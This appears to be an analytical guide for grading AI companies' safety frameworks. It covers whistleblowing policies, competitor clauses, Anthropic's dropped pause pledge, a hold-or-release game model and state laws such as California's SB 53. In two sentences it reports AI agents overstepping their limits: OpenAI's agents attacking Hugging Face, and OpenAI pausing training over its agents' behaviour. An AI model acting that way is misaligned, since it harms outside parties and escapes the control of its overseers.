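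SaferAI gave OpenAI 25% on speaking up because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy without promising not to retaliate. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy makes that promise. Graders who otherwise read only the framework should at least open the documents it refers to and record which one contains the promise.

#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

SaferAI gives Google DeepMind 0% for speaking up, while the institute gives it 5.6 out of 10. The company's framework has no whistleblowing provision, and it has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, although Google's code of conduct describes some reporting channels and bans retaliation. Most of the detail comes from the company's survey answers. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume they are truthful. Google could also change the internal policy after the survey without anyone outside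 noticing. The survey answers deserve some credit, recorded separately from the framework's score.

Meta also has a non-public general whistleblower policy and is developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will eventually reach an internal governance function, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer. But the Chief AI Officer runs the risk process and approves deployments, so a complaint that he approved a model improperly would go to him. The other recipients provide some protection if they can investigate without his permission. The simplest fix is a rule that nobody named in a report may receive it.

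xAI has the opposite profile to Google DeepMind, with 75% from SaferAI and 1.0 out of 10 from the institute. Its framework promises whistleblower protections, including for reports to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". An outside recipient is valuable because no executive at xAI can intercept the message. But a skipped approval is seldom an imminent threat, and xAI has not published the procedures that would tell an employee how to report one. SaferAI rewarded the sentence, and the institute marked xAI down for the missing procedures.

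#### Non-disparagement terms

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. Employers often ask departing staff to sign one, sometimes in return for severance pay. It can silence staff who resign over safety, who know what went wrong and no longer have a job to protect.

Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. Its policy later ruled out any non-disparagement obligation that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. OpenAI told the institute that it uses such clauses only in mutual agreements with particular people. OpenAI's confidentiality clauses can still restrict public disclosure, but they exempt reports to regulators and within the company.

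A grader should read non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses separately, because a former employee who is free to call a launch reckless may still be barred from publishing the test results that prove it. Google DeepMind is the only company with full marks for protecting people who go to the media after other channels fail, but its policy isn't public, so outsiders can't check the conditions.

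### California's whistleblower rules

Staff in California have legal protection as well as company promises. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. Because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, reporting a breach of the framework should count as reporting a violation of the law, even if nobody was in danger.

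The statute also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. They must share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses. This partly addresses the problem at Meta, since it applies whatever the company's own procedure requires. Illinois has similar protections in Senate Bill 315.

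The main gap in the law is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Tarn's Head of Safety plainly qualifies. The engineer on the release team might not, and a salesperson who hears customers describe the "preview" as an ordinary launch almost certainly doesn't. Contractors who test models aren't covered because they aren't employees. Vague wording in the framework also weakens the protection, because fewer actions would violate it.

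The law now requires companies to give safety staff in California an anonymous reporting channel, so a grader could reserve high marks for policies that go further, by covering contractors, former employees, staff in other countries or people who report an honest suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's channel, for example, appears to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations, according to AIWI.

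### Investigations and penalties

Companies do worse on investigating reports than on receiving them. The institute gives Anthropic 8 for reporting channels and 3 for investigations, and gives Meta 7 and 2. OpenAI has the highest score for investigations, 6, mostly because of its deadlines. None of the nine companies commits to watching for retaliation during the year after an investigation ends, although a manager could wait a few months before retaliating. Google DeepMind gets partial credit for letting people appeal, and the others get none.

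It is even harder to find out what happens to someone who breaks the rules. In describing the governance provisions of the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues quote no penalty for staff or executives who breach a framework, and no provision tying pay to compliance. OpenAI's vague promise of corrective action is the closest thing to a penalty. At least two companies told the institute that their whistleblowing policies include discipline for people who retaliate. A grader should not count this as a penalty for the original breach, since under such a policy Tarn's chief executive would be disciplined for firing the engineer but not for releasing the model.

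A good argument against harsh penalties is that frightened people hide their mistakes, and nobody can learn from a hidden mistake. For this reason, aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. A Tarn tester who expects to lose her job for running a test two days late will be tempted to falsify the date. Tying bonuses to the number of recorded breaches is worse, because the easiest way to keep the number low is to stop recording them.

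But this argument applies to honest mistakes, and Tarn's chief executive knew he didn't have the signature. A company can excuse promptly reported accidents and still punish people who knowingly skip a step, conceal a breach or retaliate. Tarn could write: "If an executive releases a model without a required approval, the board will withhold at least half of that year's bonus and publish its decision." The board must impose this penalty, since nobody who works for the chief executive can discipline him. A framework that names consequences for staff but not for executives should get only partial credit, because it leaves out the people with the most power to override it.

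### Comparing policy with record

A good reporting policy won't help employees who think using it will end their careers, so the Future of Life Institute also collects cases of retaliation, legal threats and safety-related departures. It asks its reviewers to give double weight to cases from the last 24 months.

Meta shows the widest gap between policy and practice. Its policy scores 4.7, not far behind the leaders, but the company took Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration after she wrote a critical memoir. Meta argued that Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her complaints went well beyond AI, but current staff can see how Meta treats a former colleague who criticises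 it in public. The institute concluded that enforcing the agreement undermined Meta's otherwise reasonable policy.

OpenAI's record is mixed. Safety staff resigned in 2024, and employees discovered that they could lose vested equity if they refused to sign non-disparagement terms. The company then corrected this by releasing most former employees from those terms. In January 2026 it fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that was the real reason. The case should lower a grader's confidence a little, and further evidence could raise or lower it.

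Three disputes at Google show why it is a mistake to count cases:

- An AI engineer claims that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions.
- Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee, claimed that Google retaliated after she reported a manager's misconduct. Google denied it, and a judge dismissed all three of her claims.
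- William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director, alleges that his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported misconduct. The institute records no reply from Google.

None of these people was reporting a breach of the Frontier Safety Framework, and one of them lost in court. Google also employs many times more people than Anthropic, so it would have more employment disputes even if both companies treated their employees equally well. The engineer's claim is the most relevant, because he objected to what the company was building.

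A lack of known retaliation cases is also hard to interpret. The institute found none at Anthropic since mid-2025, and none ever at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. At Anthropic this is a mildly good sign, because staff have a published reporting channel and fewer legal reasons to keep quiet. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no public whistleblowing policy, so the absence of cases there may mean that nobody has dared to speak up. Companies could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing figures. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens report whistleblowing statistics every year, but all nine AI companies score zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work.

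### When a company reports its own breach

When Anthropic announced version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had not fully met the requirements of the first version. Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it had been unclear how they should record changes to some placeholder tests. The company also identified evaluations in which standard techniques might have slightly improved the model's performance. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

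Anthropic deserves credit for making the admission specific enough for an outsider to compare with the policy. But Anthropic chose which lapses to describe and judged their seriousness itself, and admitting a three-day delay carries little risk.

Disclosing an accident is different from disclosing noncompliance, because a company can follow every rule and still have an accident, or break a rule without causing one. OpenAI has published a good deal about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but a report discloses noncompliance only if it identifies a commitment that the company failed to keep.

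Graders who penalise disclosed and concealed breaches equally will encourage companies to hide them. Suppose outsiders discover one hidden breach in five, and a grader deducts 10 points for any known breach. A company that discloses a breach loses 10 points, while one that hides it loses 2 on average. If the grader instead deducts 4 points for a disclosed breach and 25 for a concealed one, a company loses 4 points by disclosing and an average of 5 by hiding. In general, a company does better by disclosing a breach only if the penalty for disclosure is smaller than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of discovery.

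The discount shouldn't be so generous that a company can benefit from breaking a rule on purpose and disclosing it afterwards. If Tarn made $50 million by launching eleven days early, it would willingly give up 4 points. A grader can guard against this by deducting points under adherence according to how serious the breach was, and crediting disclosure separately under transparency. The credit should depend on the company reporting promptly and fixing the cause, and a repeat of the same breach should earn none.

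Credit should also depend on what the company admits. Tarn would get none for saying "We have strengthened our release process." It would have to publish something closer to this: "We released the model to existing customers eleven days before our Head of Safety approved its safeguards. Our framework required her approval first. The chief executive made the decision, and the board has withheld half of his bonus."

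## Testing whether commitments hold when competitors move ahead

Tarn's chief executive broke a rule when he released his model on Thursday. Slightly different wording in the framework could have allowed the same release as a response to the model his rival released on Monday. A grader has to check what each promise would still require if a competitor moved ahead with weaker safeguards.

### Four exits

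Any of these sentences would have freed Tarn from its promise to wait for the Head of Safety's approval.

| Exit | Sentence in Tarn's framework | After the rival's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor clause | "If another developer releases a comparable model without equivalent safeguards, we may lower our requirements." | Tarn invokes the exception |
| Marginal-risk threshold | "A model crosses our threshold if it adds significantly to the risk from models already available." | The rival's model is now "already available", so Tarn's may never cross the threshold |
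| Discretionary wording | "We may delay deployment until the safeguards are approved." | Tarn chooses not to delay |
| Power to amend | "We will update this framework as circumstances change." | Tarn deletes the rule on Wednesday |

The competitor clause is the easiest to find because a grader can search for words such as "competitor", "other developers" and "landscape". A marginal-risk threshold is easier to miss because it looks like an ordinary technical definition and the company never has to announce a waiver.

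For each provision that lets a company out of a commitment, the grader should ask who judges that the condition is met, what evidence they need, who must approve, and what the public learns and when. A company whose framework answers all four questions has left itself much less discretion than one whose framework answers none.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. OpenAI attached four conditions, which deserve as much attention as the clause itself:

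1. It would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

OpenAI judges the first condition itself. It could gather decent evidence by running the same 200 attacks on its own model and the rival's and publishing both results, but the announcement doesn't require this. The rival's other safeguards, such as how it monitors customers and whom it bans, would be harder to assess.

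The second condition, public acknowledgement, is the best of the four because outsiders could see whether OpenAI had met it. OpenAI must acknowledge an adjustment before making it, but it sets no minimum interval, so it could publish the notice and relax the safeguards on the same day.

The fourth condition still allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attacks and a careless rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could go down to 51% and still be more protective. Every other company with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. The third condition should prevent such a large drop, but "meaningfully" is undefined and OpenAI makes the assessment. The conditions also don't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves or withdraws its model.

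OpenAI's clause does well on public notice but badly on who judges, and it names no approver. A grader should then check whether the clause is still in force. OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address Californian and European law, though it describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two documents together describe the company's practices and may define catastrophic risk differently, so the grader has to search the latest version of both.

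### Marginal risk as a condition of release

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 used a marginal-risk threshold. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic attacks Meta had identified. Suppose Meta and a rival both finish models that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the rival releases first, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the attack. If both companies use the same test and release in the same week, each can cite the other's model, and neither has crossed its threshold.

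Such tests rest on a sensible idea. If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous instructions, withholding a second one that does the same protects few people and denies its benefits to everyone else. But the second model may be cheaper or easier to use, or reach a hundred million people who had never heard of the first. The first may also become unavailable. The Future of Life Institute notes that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026. A company that had relaxed its safeguards because of Fable 5 would then have lost its justification for doing so.

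Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose every developer promises never to release a model that raises the existing risk by more than 10%, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1%. If each release raises the risk by the full 10%, the chance is about 1.6% after five releases (1% × 1.1⁵) and about 6.7% after twenty, even though every developer has kept its promise.

A fixed baseline solves this problem. Anthropic uses one in its current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace a scarce specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Rivals' later releases can't raise that baseline, so a grader should give such a threshold more credit than one that uses the phrase "uniquely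 enable".

Meta has since replaced its 2025 text with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. A grader should search the new version for "uniquely" and for milder phrases such as "beyond existing tools", and check which date or set of models the comparison uses.

### Weaker verbs and changed pause language

SaferAI marked xAI down for changing "would" in February 2025 to "may" in August. A quick test for such wording is to ask what the company would have to do to break it, and nothing a company does can break a sentence that begins "we may".

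The most important promise is to pause development. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing. A company that says it "may consider pausing" is not required to consider a pause, or to pause after considering one.

A company may have an honest reason for choosing a weaker verb, such as discovering that no competent auditor was available. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a change log and a justification, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. xAI's February text was only a draft, so the August wording isn't a broken promise, though it still deserves its lower mark.

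Under the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or introduce additional protocols. The last option already let the company avoid a pause, since a company with a launch to protect will usually find an additional protocol. The February 2025 version added that Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, a condition that applies to much of the document.

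In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed Google DeepMind among four companies that had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and urged it to reverse the change. A grader should compare the May 2024 sentence with the equivalent passage in version 3.1 and check whether the newer passage still includes "on hold", who would order the hold, and whether the hold depends on other companies.

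### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention, partly because it had promised the most. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, dated February 2026, removed that commitment.

The old promise also had an exception, whose history GovAI traces in a footnote. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, of October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. This exception was much wider, but Anthropic's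 published list of notable changes in the second version doesn't mention it. Graders should therefore compare the full texts and use change logs only as a guide.

#### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse (ASL-3), and it hasn't lowered any existing safeguard. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

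An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it does.
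- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

The third is a competitor clause that raises standards, which GovAI calls a valuable addition. The second is fragile because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive rival can stop it from applying. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic independently had an 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, its chance of obtaining it about all five would be 0.8⁵, or 33%.

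Version 3.0 also began requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed. If Anthropic relies even partly on marginal risk while it considers the industry's absolute risk high, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to alert the public and seek regulation. This is a better safeguard than the one in OpenAI's clause because it names who must approve.

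#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all showed restraint but each loses by showing it alone. Catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. If one stops to build safeguards while others carry on with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research or benefit the public. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

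Anthropic gives further reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. It had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would be a clear public event that persuaded governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

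Governments have moved slowly, and the political climate has turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards planned for more capable models may be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that its strictest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

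Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. If a Risk Report has less drastic consequences, staff may find it easier to write an honest one.

#### The objection and the replies

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Their criticism covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, some of which cited their competitors as a reason for the change. If each company may lower its standards because another has, the first to do so gains speed and others soon follow. Their retreat then seems to justify the first company's decision not to wait for them. These companies also changed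 their pledges as they approached their red lines, when a promise to stop matters most.

GovAI adds that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to solve the collective action problem. A report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not have that effect. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports.

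The best defense of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is that it was never likely to pause anyway. GovAI's researchers already doubted that it would, and they compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, with a strong motive to understate the risk it was adding, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that officially breaking a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, though he thinks Anthropic now relies on arguments that merely seem reasonable to Anthropic.

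But the collective action problem doesn't explain everything Anthropic left out. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, or minimum staffing for its safety goals. Neither would slow it down much in a race. The main argument also depends on Anthropic's belief that it is the careful developer that mustn't fall behind. Any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, nobody holds back. One of them may be right, but an outsider could only tell which by comparing their safeguards.

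Executives also still have a motive to understate risk. They once had a reason to say that a model was below the threshold, and now they have a reason to say that the comparison with competitors played only a supporting role, because a major role would bring in the board and the trust.

Much of this debate is irrelevant to grading adherence. Anthropic may have been wise to change its policy, but it now promises less about pausing than it did, so its grade on that promise should fall. Its candour about the change should count towards its transparency grade.

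#### Amendments before and after

A company that can amend its policy can undo any promise in it, including an unconditional one. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the company's policy, but the company can wait until the day the change takes effect to publish the new text, so the public may get no warning. A grader can learn more from how a company has used its power to amend than from the rules for amendment.

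| Version of Anthropic's policy | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider competitor clause | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard for ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment; new Risk Reports; board and trust approve major marginal-risk arguments | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic may consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover | No new duty |
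| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, see fully unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

The May 2025 change is a good test case because it narrowed the standard just before the standard first applied to a model, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month. Anthropic said the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the few employees who might steal one hardly affected it. That is plausible and may be correct. The timing still matters, because a company that finds a rule too strict only when it is about to apply will do the same with the next rule. Tarn could avoid this suspicion by promising that any model already in testing must meet the version in force when the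 tests began.

### An illustrative game with two developers

In this invented example, competing developers A and B each have a model whose safeguards aren't ready, and must either hold or release it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A and B choose once, at the same time. If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by holding and 2 by releasing. A does better by releasing in both cases, and the same is true of B, so both release and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held.

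If A and B both announce beforehand that they will hold, their payoffs stay the same, so each still gains by releasing. For the promise to work, breaking it must carry a penalty. If that penalty, such as a fine or lost customers, reduces A's payoff by more than 1 point, A does better by holding, whatever B does.

Without such a penalty, A can promise to hold only as long as B holds. If A could see B release and respond at once, A would release too, and B would get 2 instead of 4. B would do better to hold and get 3. The same reasoning works over many rounds. If B releases first, it gets 4 in that round and 2 in each later round, instead of 3 every time. It gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each later round, so it does at least as well by holding if there is at least a 50% chance of another round after each one.

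This depends on A detecting B's release in time. If A does so with probability *q*, B expects 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 2*q*, from releasing and 3 from holding, so holding is at least as good only if *q* is at least 50%. False alarms raise this threshold. If B holds, but there is a probability *f* that A wrongly believes B has released and releases in response, B expects only 3 − 2*f* from holding. B then has a reason to hold only if *q* − *f* is at least 50%. A detection rate of 80% with a false alarm rate of 10% meets this condition, but with rates of 55% and 20%, both developers go back to releasing.

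The game also shows why the default matters. GovAI observes that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if competitors didn't match them, but now starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Suppose neither developer can see what the other is doing. If both have promised to hold unless they see a release, both hold, but if both have promised to hold only once they see the other holding, both release. This difference matters in practice because Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies.

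Real developers may not have these payoffs. If B would rather race than have both stop, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, no conditional promise from A will restrain it. There are also more than two developers to monitor. Both points support Anthropic's pessimism about acting alone, but they don't support replacing a condition that outsiders could check with one that only the company can judge.

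### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026 several companies proposed something close to the conditional promise in the game. According to the Future of Life Institute's July report, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms.

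The developers were right to ask for verification, since a conditional promise fails without it. But the institute found that no company had committed to moving first, and that the proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would settle disputes. In the game, both developers then release, even though each truthfully says it would prefer to hold. A developer could start with less than a full stop, such as holding one model for 30 days, letting outside inspectors confirm it, and extending the hold only if a rival does the same.

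OpenAI unilaterally stopped some of its training in August and September 2026. This shows that a leading company can tolerate a short pause, at least after an embarrassing incident. It is weak evidence that commitments hold under competition, because OpenAI was responding to its own agents' behaviour and hadn't promised to stop for any set period. Anthropic's chief executive has called for regulators who could block risky releases. Such regulators would do more to change developers' incentives, because a developer that held back its model would no longer depend on its rivals' goodwill.

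A grader should give these statements no credit as commitments until the company defines the trigger and says what it will do when it is met. The statements are still evidence of what the company thinks is possible. A company that publicly endorses verifiable limits has less excuse for leaving its own competitor clause unverifiable.

### A scale for grading commitments

| Score | Type of commitment | How to recognise it |
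|---|---|---|
| 3 | Unconditional | A competitor's conduct changes nothing |
| 2 | Conditional and verifiable | Someone outside the company can check the condition before the company acts on it |
| 1 | Conditional and self-judged | The company decides whether the condition is met |
| 0 | Purely discretionary | Nothing the company does could break it |

The grader should score each commitment separately, because one framework often contains several types. These are scores for some of the commitments in this section, using the versions discussed.

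| Commitment | Who judges | Evidence required | Approval | Public notice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections | No condition to judge | None | None needed | Updates in Risk Reports | 3 |
| Anthropic will delay while clearly in the lead | Anthropic | "Clear evidence" about competitors | None specified | None specified | 1 |
| Anthropic will seek approval if marginal risk plays a major role | Presumably the CEO and RSO | Comparison with competitors | Board and trust | Risk Report, possibly redacted | 1 |
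| OpenAI will keep its safeguards unless a rival releases without comparable ones (2025) | OpenAI | "Rigorous" confirmation | None named | Before the change | 1 |
| Meta will stop a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack (2025) | Meta | Comparison with other means of attack | None for the comparison | None for the comparison | 1 |
| xAI "may" take a safety measure (August 2025) | xAI | None | None | None | 0 |

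Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This statement is probably sincere, but it also scores 0 because no outsider could show that Anthropic had not strongly considered a pause.

None of these commitments scores 2, though a 2 may be worth more to the public than a 3 when a promise is hard to keep. A company facing a determined rival is likely to abandon an unconditional promise to pause but might keep a conditional one whose burden it can bear. The scale measures how much room a promise leaves the company, not whether the promise is wise or likely to survive, so a grader who expects a company to abandon a promise that scored 3 should say so beside the score.

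The score should also be reported with the notice period for amendments. Anthropic scores 3 for its ASL-3 protections, with a notice period of zero days, leaving aside any legal limits on changing a framework. The same score with 60 days' notice would reflect a much stronger commitment, because staff, customers and regulators would have time to object before a change took effect.

Tarn could earn a 2 with this commitment: "We will not lower our biological safeguards unless an outside evaluator, approved by our board, confirms that another developer has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. The evaluator will publish its finding 14 days before we change anything, and we will restore our safeguards within 14 days if that model is withdrawn." Under this rule, Tarn couldn't have used the rival's launch on Monday to justify a release on Thursday.

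## Checking what can be enforced from outside the company

Suppose Tarn has broken its own rule and its board has done nothing. An attorney general, a regulator or an investor may still be able to act, but only if some law gives them grounds to. A grader can establish how much legal force a framework has by asking six questions.

| Question | What to look for | How Tarn could escape |
|---|---|---|
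| Which document does the law cover? | The text the company has designated as its legal framework | The rule is in a separate, voluntary policy |
| What counts as a breach? | Failing to follow the framework | The law only requires Tarn to publish one |
| Who can act? | A named authority, or private plaintiffs | The only authority is busy with other cases |
| What evidence can they demand? | Subpoenas, audits, access to the model | The authority sees only what Tarn publishes |
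| What remedy follows? | Orders to stop, or fines that exceed the profit | Tarn pays and keeps the money from the launch |
| May the company rewrite the document first? | Notice before a change takes effect | Tarn deletes the rule on Wednesday |

Graders most often get the second question wrong, because they confuse a duty to have a framework with a duty to follow it. If the law only requires Tarn to publish a framework, Tarn did nothing illegal on Thursday, since its framework was on its website the whole time. If the law requires Tarn to follow the framework, Tarn broke the law by releasing the model without the Head of Safety's approval. Some laws also require companies to be honest about their compliance. Tarn would violate that duty if it announced that its Head of Safety had approved the launch, but not if it admitted that she hadn't.

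### California's SB 53

California imposes all three duties. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

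In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore have no force under the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework raises a similar question about promises that appear only in its Preparedness Framework. A grader should find the document that the company has designated for SB 53 and check whether it repeats or incorporates the promise.

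The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, two of which concern governance. One is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The other is how it sets up internal practices to make sure all this happens. Neither requires a named decision-maker or a safety officer who can refuse, but a company that voluntarily writes such a rule into its framework has to follow it.

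The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Existing customers are third parties, so Tarn's claim that its release was only a "preview" would be hard to sustain under the statute. Tarn could still argue that "deploy" means something different in its framework, so a carefully written framework would adopt the statutory definition.

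SB 53 also limits one of the ways companies can avoid safety requirements by comparing themselves with competitors. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already public in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so a rival's chatbot doesn't count as a public source.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The statute doesn't define how to count violations, so Tarn's eleven days without a signature might count as one violation or eleven.

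The state gets some evidence automatically. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and, by default every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years. But an incident counts as critical only in narrow circumstances, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A skipped approval doesn't count, so the state would need a subpoena or a tip from one of the employees the law protects to learn of one. An early draft would have helped. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. Legislators dropped the audits and, according to a later Assembly analysis, also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

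The weakest part of the law is its rule on amendments. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give notice beforehand. Tarn could delete its approval rule on Wednesday, release the model on Thursday, and publish the new text and its justification the following month. When it released the model, it would still have to publish a report summarising the steps it took to fulfil its framework, and any false statement in that report could be a separate violation.

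### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators amended it to use California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general can sue. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that, according to the law firm Davis Polk, will enforce some of the provisions.

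New York's penalty clause may be narrower than California's, so graders should read it closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the law as first enacted, mentions lawsuits over reporting failures and false statements. California's clause also covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If the final New York text has no equivalent, a company that broke its framework and admitted it might owe no penalty there.

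The new office could matter more than the fines because it has the authority to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Depending on how far that authority extends, the office might be able to require frameworks to identify who approves a launch, which California's legislature did not do.

Illinois went further on evidence with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to mandate such audits. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*,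 written before the bill became law, says they apply to developers that fail to follow their own frameworks or fail to obtain the audit.

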